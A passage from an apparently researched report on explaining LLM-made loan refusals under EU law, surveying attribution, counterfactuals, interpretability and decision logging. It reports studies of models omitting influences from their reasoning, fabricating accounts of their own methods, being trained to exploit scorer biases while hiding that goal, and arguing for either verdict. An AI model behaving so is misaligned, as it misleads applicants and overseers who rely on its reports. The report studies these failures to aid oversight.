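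A worst-case theorem may not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained 10 small neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether the shares could be used to predict if raising a factor would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but all the methods did badly on images. These models were much simpler than LLMs, so the results give little reason to expect the shares to be more reliable for the lender.

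Some tests still work despite the theorems. All the usual methods work on a linear model, such as a lender's scorecard. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls at one point, is reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also test a specific factor directly by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether 10 pixels in an image affect the output, detecting a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. That estimate assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change, and nobody has established such a limit for an LLM that reads letters.

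### Correlated factors and single words

Attribution also becomes unstable when two factors carry much of the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a lender training a credit model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. SHAP can rank income as the most important factor in about half of the models and the debt ratio in the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

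If one model relies on income and its replacement on the debt ratio, their explanations can differ and each still be right about its own model. The CJEU asked for an explanation of the procedure actually applied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the shares over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the data can't separate two factors. That is sensible for studying what predicts repayment, but the average may not describe the model that refused the applicant, and the lender can't train 25 LLMs.

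For an LLM, somebody also has to decide what counts as a factor. Software can easily give every word in the letter a share, but "two" and "months" are not reasons. A low income may not correspond to any words, because it appears in the bank statement as missing deposits. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) recalls earlier studies in which lawyers saw texts with the most influential fragments highlighted. The lawyers found the highlighting alien because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. The lender could group the words into facts such as "two low months" before calculating the shares, but the explanation would then depend on who grouped them.

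### The nearest file that would have passed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a different kind of explanation for the GDPR in 2017. They wanted to tell people what would have had to be different, which doesn't require opening the model. In its simplest form, the method looks for the file x′ that is closest to the applicant's file x and gets the other decision:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

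The distance d needs a common scale for euros, months and anything else that can change. One that they proposed divides each change by the typical deviation of that factor from its median:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Suppose the typical deviation is 400 euros for monthly income and 3,000 euros for loan size. Raising income by 800 euros then has a distance of 2, and reducing the loan from 12,000 to 9,000 euros has a distance of 1. If either change would lead to approval, the method reports the smaller loan. This explanation is true but doesn't help an applicant who needs 12,000 euros. Other programs return several alternatives, and a lender can exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

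The search answers the question that attribution can't, because it has to find a file that gets the other decision. With an LLM, the lender has to run each file many times. If the original passes in 70% of runs and the changed one in 90%, the lender needs about 60 runs of each for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The lender must also make each change without disturbing anything else in the file. A higher deposit in March changes every later balance, and a careless edit to the layout could change the score by itself.

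### Asking the model for the change

It would take less work to ask the LLM which change would have reversed its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are true. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could get the model's prediction for every one and knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model for a change that would reverse a decision, and tried that change in a fresh conversation.

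When the researchers asked the seven models for any change that would work, the suggested changes worked 97% of the time on average. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, this fell to 36%, and no model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the models often suggested very large changes. When asked how a house could be worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases.

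If the models explained a refused loan, their two habits would lead them to say "with an income of 20,000 euros a month, you would have been approved", which is probably true but useless, or "with 20 euros more, you would have been approved", which sounds helpful but is probably false.

Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the failed suggestions still failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Reasoning models did no better than other models. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

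A more recent study found more encouraging results for larger models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short logical puzzles so that their own answers would change. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit the passages that people had marked as relevant.

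The two studies measured different things. Film reviews are easy to edit, because replacing "terrible" with "great" will usually reverse the verdict. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit kept, but they couldn't know the smallest edit that would have worked. The loan is closer to the tables of numbers, because an applicant wants to know how much more income would have been enough. Both studies used models that are now at least a year old, so current ones may do better.

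Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify its key reasons before editing the text. The edits became smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but they reversed the model's answer less reliably. A lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less reliable method.

Still, a model's suggestions can be a useful starting point. The lender could ask for ten possible changes to the applicant's file, run the model many times on each changed file, and report only those changes that made a clear difference. The applicant would then receive a tested statement, even if most of the suggestions were wrong.

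### The model's own account

The refused applicant's recommendation mentions irregular income before it gives the score of 57, so these words could have influenced the score, unlike an explanation that the lender requests after the decision. But reasoning that comes before an answer can still leave out factors that influenced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models solved examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. On questions about people, the models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them with other details.

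Those models didn't produce long chains of thought, as later ones do. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and an honest account should have mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

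These rates are for models from early 2025, and we can't infer from them how often Claude Opus 5 would mention a hint. They also measure only omissions, so a model that leaves out the professor may still correctly report the other considerations that led to its answer. A chain of thought that mentions something improper is worth investigating, even if many others leave such things out. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning revealed a mistaken belief about the scorer that their actions alone would hardly have shown. But because a model's account often leaves out influences, an omission doesn't prove that the influence was absent. The applicant's name or the layout of the statements may still have changed the score even if the recommendation doesn't mention it.

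The lender could test its own system the same way. It could add to some old files a note saying that a branch manager expects a refusal, then check whether the score falls and whether the recommendation mentions the note. This would test the written recommendation, but not the full chain of thought. Evidence from inside models also suggests that their accounts can be wrong as well as incomplete.

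A model might also explain the same decision differently to different people. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested this with 80 pairs of prompts about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each prompt stated a decision for the model to explain, and the prompts in a pair differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by a name. Five LLMs produced 400 pairs of explanations. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 30 words, and also differed in tone, reading difficulty and frequency of hedging.

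The reported p-values are below 10^−62, but they are much weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Veldanda tested whether the size of the difference in length was greater than zero, and two texts about different people almost always differ in length. The study describes no control comparing two names from the same group, which would show how much the lengths differ without a demographic contrast.

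The comparisons that also recorded which group did worse are more informative, but they give only weak evidence that some groups receive worse explanations. Only 4 of the 25 were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Explanations for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians and were slightly harder to read, but these two results came from only eight prompt pairs.

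The experiment also produced a more worrying result, unrelated to demographics. For one measurement, the same models had to justify the opposite decision about the same person, and they did so every time except for four technical errors. If an LLM can justify both approving and refusing a loan on identical facts, a convincing letter is very weak evidence of why a particular applicant was refused.

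### Matching the methods to the law

The table below compares the three families of methods with the list of what an explanation must contain. It leaves out the decision itself and how to contest it, which the lender can supply without any of these methods.

| Legal item | Feature attribution | Counterfactual that the lender has tested | The model's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Data used | Partly: factors with a measured influence | Only the data it changes | Names some data, may leave out others |
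| 3. Procedure actually applied | No | No | Only as an unverified claim |
| 4. Influence on this result | Partly: an average over altered files | Partly: the effect of one change | Only as an unverified claim |
| 5. What would have changed the result | No | Yes, as a rate over many runs | Only as a suggestion to test |
| 6. A true account | True of a narrow question that readers easily mistake for another | True of the change that was tested | Unknown without separate tests |
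| 7. Plain language | Difficult, especially for single words | Yes | Yes |

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared ten explainable AI (XAI) methods more formally in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by what each article of the AI Act seems to require. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1.

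SHAP's first place depends heavily on the judgement that it is perfectly faithful. Its score of 0.80 is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. The faithfulness score is defensible if an explanation only has to report average contributions correctly, since exact SHAP values do that by definition. But an applicant may want to know what to change, and in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP was close to guessing on that question. If we lower its two faithfulness ratings from 5 to 2, the same as LIME's, its total falls to 0.60 and it drops to fifth place. Sovrano and colleagues found that their ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they report no such test for the ratings themselves.

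The ratings are based on published research on each method, not new experiments. ChatGPT proposed the first set, and the researchers changed every one. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores don't prove compliance, and they suggest combining methods. For example, a lender could keep SHAP values in its technical file and give the applicant a counterfactual. This is reasonable, but combining two partial explanations doesn't reveal the procedure actually used to reach the decision.

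### Justifying the decision instead

Górski argues that lenders and lawyers are asking for the wrong thing. Technical explanations describe how a system arrived at its result, but in Górski's view a person who wants to contest a refusal needs a justification, which would set out the facts of the case and the relevant rules of law and contract, and connect them in an argument. Similarly, we expect a judge to give reasons that would support a ruling and that a higher court can examine, not to describe the neurons that fired or the mood that led to it. Górski compares a credit score to an expert's opinion in a Polish court. Judges rarely depart from such opinions, but they can't justify a ruling by saying only that an expert has decided.

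This would help the applicant more than a list of shares such as "low income: −10", which they could do very little with. If the lender writes that its lending policy requires an income of at least 1,500 euros every month, and that the applicant's income was lower in February and March, the applicant can reply that a customer paid late, or that the policy makes no sense for self-employed people.

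A justification may have nothing to do with the decision. In the Finnish case, the lender could have justified the refusal with ordinary remarks about risk, and the man would never have learned that a woman would have received the loan. The CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" seems to rule out such a justification. Górski suggests that LLMs supported by a layer of logical rules could write the justifications, but warns that LLMs can invent facts. Veldanda's experiment suggests that they can also argue for whichever result they are given.

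The comparison with judges also omits that a higher court can overturn a ruling if the judge's reasons are bad. The lender's letter would be comparable only if the lender treated the reasons in it as binding and reversed the refusal whenever they proved false or insufficient. The lender would then have to use an employee or a fixed rule to decide on the stated grounds, so the justification would also describe the procedure actually applied.

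Several researchers who found faults in technical explanations still think partial ones are worth having. Kalyvas and colleagues regard a model's counterfactuals as useful evidence about its behaviour if someone checks them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that it is often possible to answer a precise question reliably, even though no set of shares is enough to answer every question. Górski accepts that engineers can use technical explanations to look for errors and bias.

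Their position fits the Finnish case well. The man needed only one true statement about his case, and a lender can test such a statement by changing one fact and rerunning the model. But someone has to think of which fact to test. If the model had lowered the score because of the layout of a bank statement, neither the applicant nor the employee reviewing the refusal would be likely to ask about it.

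## Tests of methods that read a model's internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the network's internal computation. Such a trace might reveal an influence that nobody had thought to test, such as the layout of a bank statement. They have found real intermediate steps behind some answers, but their methods still miss much of the computation and need access that the lender doesn't have.

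### From neurons to features

While an LLM processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Reading them directly doesn't help much, because a single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. This is probably due to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

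For example, two neurons could store three concepts as directions: irregular income as (1, 0), gambling as (−0.5, 0.87) and high rent as (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could then mean gambling or high rent. Someone who knew the directions could tell which by reading both neurons, as long as only one concept was present at a time. Researchers have to find the directions without a list of the concepts, and they call the directions they find "features".

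A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for features. In its basic form, it turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises strong features, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate a feature most and give the feature a label, such as "Texas". The training does not guarantee that the label is right.

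### Building an attribution graph

An SAE can show which features are active, but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, presents a method for tracing these links. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates part of the network's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. The transcoder replaces the MLP blocks, which process information at each token, with features that each read from one layer and can affect all later ones. The resulting replacement model is easier for researchers to interpret than the original.

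For one particular prompt, the researchers hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how the network moves information between tokens. They also add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, so that both give the same output. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then a simple product:

influence = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the strength of feature s, and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to t. Suppose in a graph for the loan, "missing deposits" has strength 2 and weight 1.5 towards "risky borrower", while "long-standing customer" has strength 1 and weight −1. They contribute +3 and −1, so "risky borrower" receives 2 in total. An attribution graph contains all such influences, from the tokens of the prompt to the probability of the next token.

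Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the features and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

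Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers had to test it on the original, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". These interventions are much better evidence than the graph alone, because the researchers changed a supposed cause and got the effect they expected. *ADAG* (2026) notes that other researchers found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so the finding isn't limited to one company's model.

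A medical example is closer to the loan. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked the model which further symptom to check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its features for pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, which the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis it had also represented. A similar graph for the loan might run from missing deposits, through an unstated judgement about risk, to a low score. But the medical example was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the model often used many rules of thumb at once, some less medically sound.

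### Adding 36 and 59

In the same study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. The graph showed two parallel calculations. One added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and estimated a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, and combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. To describe its own method accurately, the model would have needed a connection between the two, which training doesn't necessarily create.

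Earlier tests of written reasoning showed that models leave out factors that influenced their answers. This example shows that a model can also describe a procedure it didn't use, even when its answer is right and there is no reason to conceal the real one. Likewise, if the loan model writes that it "weighed income against outgoings", this may describe how people assess loans rather than how the model arrived at 57.

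In another test, the researchers gave the model a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, and ended with multiplying by 5. They told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation consistently arrived at the new one, as the graph had suggested it would.

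### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model computed.

One reason is that the replacement model is inaccurate. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a small research model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token for only 50% of prompts, though the test was demanding because it excluded the easiest tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, where 0 is perfect. The error terms make up the difference for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. In one sample graph from the research model, only 61% of the influence from prompt to output ran entirely through features.

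Matching outputs also doesn't prove that the replacement model works the same way as the original. When the researchers disturbed both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can also omit how the model reached a judgement. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it answered B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. A graph for the loan could similarly show only what the applicant already suspected, that the score was low because the model had marked the file as risky.

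Labels can be wrong too. The researchers had labeled one addition feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "6 plus 9", even though they could check every combination of numbers. A label such as "irregular income" would be much harder to check.

The loan would also be a difficult case because the prompts in the successful examples were short, while a year of bank statements is long. Each graph explains only one token, and a one-page recommendation might have 500. A graph for the score wouldn't explain why the model had written the words before it, including "irregular income". At best, it would explain why 57 had, say, a 12% probability at that point, but not why the random draw produced 57 instead of 61.

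When the method works, a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, before any interventions. If 1,000 refused applicants a year asked for an explanation, tracing one token for each would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at that pace. If the method also worked for a quarter of loan files, about 250 applicants would get something useful.

### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

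A feature can look meaningful but have little practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They compared the features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with new jailbreaks.

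The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was given only activations rebuilt by an SAE, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

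The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It did find one use for the features, which was spotting accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for this kind of task with simpler methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features built into artificial data.

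The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not work better on new prompts. He sees more value in using features to control a model when no suitable training data exist. For example, if researchers know that a classifier relies on gender, they can remove the features for gender without collecting examples that isolate it. He conceded that simply deleting gendered words also did well in his own test of this idea.

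A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed priorities because of several failed applications and known defects, not just this experiment. Both sides agreed that SAEs can still suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour. A probe that detects misread statements would be useful to the lender as an alarm but not as an explanation. The negative results also make it risky to put a feature's label in a letter to the applicant without an intervention to support it.

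### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

An intervention can support an explanation without ruling out others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for every possible explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A lender could use XOR to flag inconsistent files, those where a debt appears in only one of two documents, the letter and the bank statements. The network could test whether the debt appears in at least one document but not in both. It could instead test whether the debt appears in the letter only or in the statements only. The two procedures always give the same result.

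Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, which made about 45,500 across all the circuits. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and searched the network for places that responded to interventions as each procedure predicted. They found matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

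Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. The researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

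These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues did not test attribution graphs. They accept that LLMs may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They add that, from a practical standpoint, several explanations can be acceptable if each one predicts the behaviour and helps control it.

That view suits the applicant fairly well. Either description of the consistency check would tell them that the debt appeared in only one document, and what to correct. The legal difficulty is explaining the "procedure actually applied". If two incompatible descriptions pass every available test, the lender can truthfully report which data mattered and what would have changed the result, but it can't truthfully claim to have found the steps that led from the data to the result.

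### Putting internal states into words

Attribution graphs take an expert to read, so researchers have also looked for ways to turn internal states into words. *ADAG* uses an LLM to describe what activates each group of features and how the group affects the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a more direct tool, the Jacobian lens.

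A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the Jacobian lens measures how internal activations affect, on average over many contexts, what the model eventually writes. If a pattern of activations tends to make the word "gambling" more likely later, the lens can read it as "gambling" before the model writes the word, or even if it never does.

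Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns the lens can read the J-space. They report that the model can name what is in the J-space, hold content there on request and use it for intermediate steps of reasoning. Anthropic gives the example that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost more complex abilities.

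In the loan case, if "gambling" became active while the model read a loan repayment, the provider could catch the false debt before the model finished its recommendation. However, Anthropic also reports that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, so an influence such as layout might never appear as a word. An active word also may not have changed the score, and the provider would have to suppress it and run the file again to find out whether it did.

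The evidence is new and comes mostly from the company that built the model. Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged questions with one of the researchers while the study was still being revised, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is more like a review than a replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and notes that the results don't settle whether Claude has experiences, though that question makes no difference to the refused applicant.

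### Forecasts from internal signals

Developers could also examine internal signals before release to predict behaviour that their tests haven't produced. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this goal. One of these biases favoured poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself.

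A feature for such biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject. It was active in only one of the same requests when they removed the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. A developer who found a feature like this in a new model would have good reason to run more tests.

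But these researchers knew that the model had a hidden goal and what it was. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computation in a real safety check, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The earlier experiment, which used internal signals to predict how a model's answers would change after narrow training, has the same limitation. It can help testers find vulnerable topics, but it doesn't show that the other topics are safe.

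During use, linear probes are more practical because they need little enough computation to run on every request. Smith and colleagues expect them to be useful for monitoring unsafe behaviour. A probe for false gambling debts would need examples to learn from, but the lender's 40,000 annual applications contain only about 20. The provider would probably have to create thousands of artificial examples, then check that the probe also works on real files.

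### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to build a model whose output has to pass through concepts that people can name. A concept-bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input, and then calculates its output from those estimates alone. In the simplest version, the last step is a weighted sum:

score = b + Σ_k w_k c_k

Suppose the starting value b is 75. "Irregular income" has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of −15, and "high rent" has a strength of 0.6 and a weight of −10. The score is 75 − 12 − 6 = 57. The lender could tell the applicant exactly what each concept contributed, and that the score would have been 69 without the irregular income. Marks says such networks are the only other technique he knows of that could remove a known bias without data that isolate it. With such a network, the lender in the Finnish loan case could have seen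 a concept for gender and set its weight to 0, although other concepts might still have revealed gender.

The explanation is exact only for the last step. If an LLM estimates the strength of "irregular income" at 0.8, the applicant still can't learn why. A badly scanned statement could have raised the estimate.

Guide Labs set out to extend the idea to a general-purpose LLM with Steerling (2026). This is harder because the concepts have to include all the information the model needs to choose its next word. If the designer allows only named concepts, the model loses any information they don't cover. Adding an unnamed channel preserves more of the performance but leaves more of the output unexplained. The probes that did worse on rebuilt activations suggest that losing information this way can matter, but they don't measure how much performance a model would lose if it learned its concepts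 from the start.

The lender could estimate how much accuracy it would lose with the interpretable model by running the same 20,000 checked files through both models and comparing their errors. An average score on public benchmarks wouldn't be enough for this either. If the interpretable model reported nonexistent gambling debts in one file out of 1,000 instead of one in 2,000, it would harm 20 more applicants a year, and clearer letters might not justify that harm.

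### What the lender could use

The lender uses its model through an API, a connection that lets its software send files and receive text. The table shows what each method could offer a refused applicant if it works as intended.

| Method | Does it concern the applicant's data? | Could the applicant understand it? | Does it cover the whole decision? | Could the lender use it through the API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
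| Attribution graph | Yes, where it leads back to the file | Only after an expert simplifies it | No, it covers one token, with gaps | No |
| Linear probe | Only as a warning about the file | Yes, but it gives no reason | No | Only if the provider runs it |
| Jacobian lens | Indirectly, through words active while the model reads the file | The words, but not their effect on the score | No, it leaves out most processing | Only if the provider runs it |
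| Concept bottleneck | Yes, as strengths of named concepts | Yes | Only the step from concepts to score | Only if the provider offers such a model and returns the strengths |

Of the items on the legal list, these methods could help most with showing how the data influenced the result and whether a stated reason is true. To find out what would have changed the result, it is simpler to change the file and rerun the original model, which also tests that model directly.

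Outside researchers can already trace the internal computation of some open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides free software for this, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) obtained attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, through the public service Neuronpedia. The lender could switch to a model of this size if the model read bank statements well enough. But it couldn't use a graph of the small model to explain a refusal by the model it rents, because the graph would describe a different network.

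For now, the lender would probably learn more from investigating one recurring error than from a graph for every applicant. Smith and colleagues still consider SAEs promising for exploring unexplained failures. If the lender collected the files with false gambling debts, the provider could look for features those files share and suppress them to see whether the error disappears. The lender could ask for this help in its contract. If the cause was one bank's layout, the lender could search its old files for that layout, correct the refusals and tell those applicants what had gone wrong.

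## Engineering evidence on records, replay and the design of decision pipelines

To correct old refusals after finding an error, the lender has to know which files the faulty version of its system handled. It can record this without understanding the network, because most of a decision pipeline is ordinary software that assembles the request, stores the answer and compares the score with 60. The lender controls that software and can change it to account for much of a decision, even if the LLM stays opaque.

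### What a decision record has to contain

A log of inputs and outputs would hold the applicant's documents and the recommendation with its 57. If the applicant complained four months later, after the lender had reworded its system prompt twice and switched to a newer model, nobody could tell from the log which instructions or model had produced the 57. Jankov and Piernot warn that without version records and change logs, it can be impossible to determine which configuration led to a contested result.

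A more useful record would have these fields:

| Field | Question it can settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Did the decision come before or after an update? |
| Full system prompt | Did the instructions mention irregular income? |
| Documents as the model received them | Did the scanning software garble a page? |
| Settings that the software actually sent | Could a rerun use the same settings? |
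| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Which exchange rate did the model get that day? |
| Raw output, including failed attempts | Did an earlier attempt produce a different score? |
| The software's reading of that output | Did the model write 57, or did the software misread it? |
| Threshold in force | Was the limit 60 on that date? |
| Human action, with the time and reason | Did anyone read the file before the refusal? |

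A record can have all these fields and still be wrong. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of LLMs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero, although the software had never sent a temperature. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered a default, and the logs didn't distinguish defaults from real decisions. The software also rewrote the logs of cases where the decision had changed between runs, leaving the tool results blank. If the lender's software entered a score of 0 whenever it failed to find one, it would refuse those applicants because of a formatting problem, and the log would record the 0 as the model's score.

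*DFAH-Bench* (2026), a later study by Khatchadourian, uses the term "capture fidelity" for whether a record preserves what ran. The lender could test this by sending files with known tool calls through the pipeline and comparing those calls with the log.

In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent examined the same negative-price trade in three runs and chose to quarantine it each time. In one run it also called a tool that alerts a human, which a fuller record would show but a log of final decisions would not. But the study doesn't show that richer records save engineers time or help reviewers make better decisions. Even a perfect record of the refused loan would not explain why the model wrote 57.

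### Draft standards and the case for keeping less

The AI Act requires a system like the lender's to keep logs but doesn't list what they must contain. Two standards are meant to fill that gap. The European one, the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition doesn't mention the person affected, so a log could satisfy it without helping the lender explain a refusal.

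The draft also requires an organisation to keep the logs if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, until someone can identify and attribute that harm. This may take much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

The international standard is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that it supplies the technical foundation, while the European standard connects this to the AI Act. When Smith wrote in June 2026, the international standard had just reached its final draft, and the European draft had gone out for comment on 28 May. CEN lists the European standard for publication in May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin for credit systems. Systems that follow it would be presumed to conform with the duties it covers, but only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

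Fuller records conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A related principle limits how long it may keep that data. A year of bank statements can reveal an illness, a religious donation or a union membership. The lender would store 40,000 such files a year in case someone disputes a decision.

Removing names or account numbers would protect applicants but could make a replay unreliable, because even small changes to a document can change an LLM's score. The lender could instead keep only a hash, a short code computed from the file. A hash can show that a file has changed, but as Khatchadourian points out, explaining the change requires the content. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the whole file under restricted access for as long as a dispute is likely, and afterwards keep only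 the facts that affected the decision, provided the lender knows which facts those were.

### Running the same decision again

A replay runs a recorded decision again with the same model, settings and inputs to check whether the output is the same. The lender first has to pin the model version by naming a dated version in every request, because the provider can redirect a general name to a newer model. Names can also be ambiguous for models on the lender's own computers. One local model in Khatchadourian's records had a name ending in "latest", which doesn't identify a fixed set of parameters.

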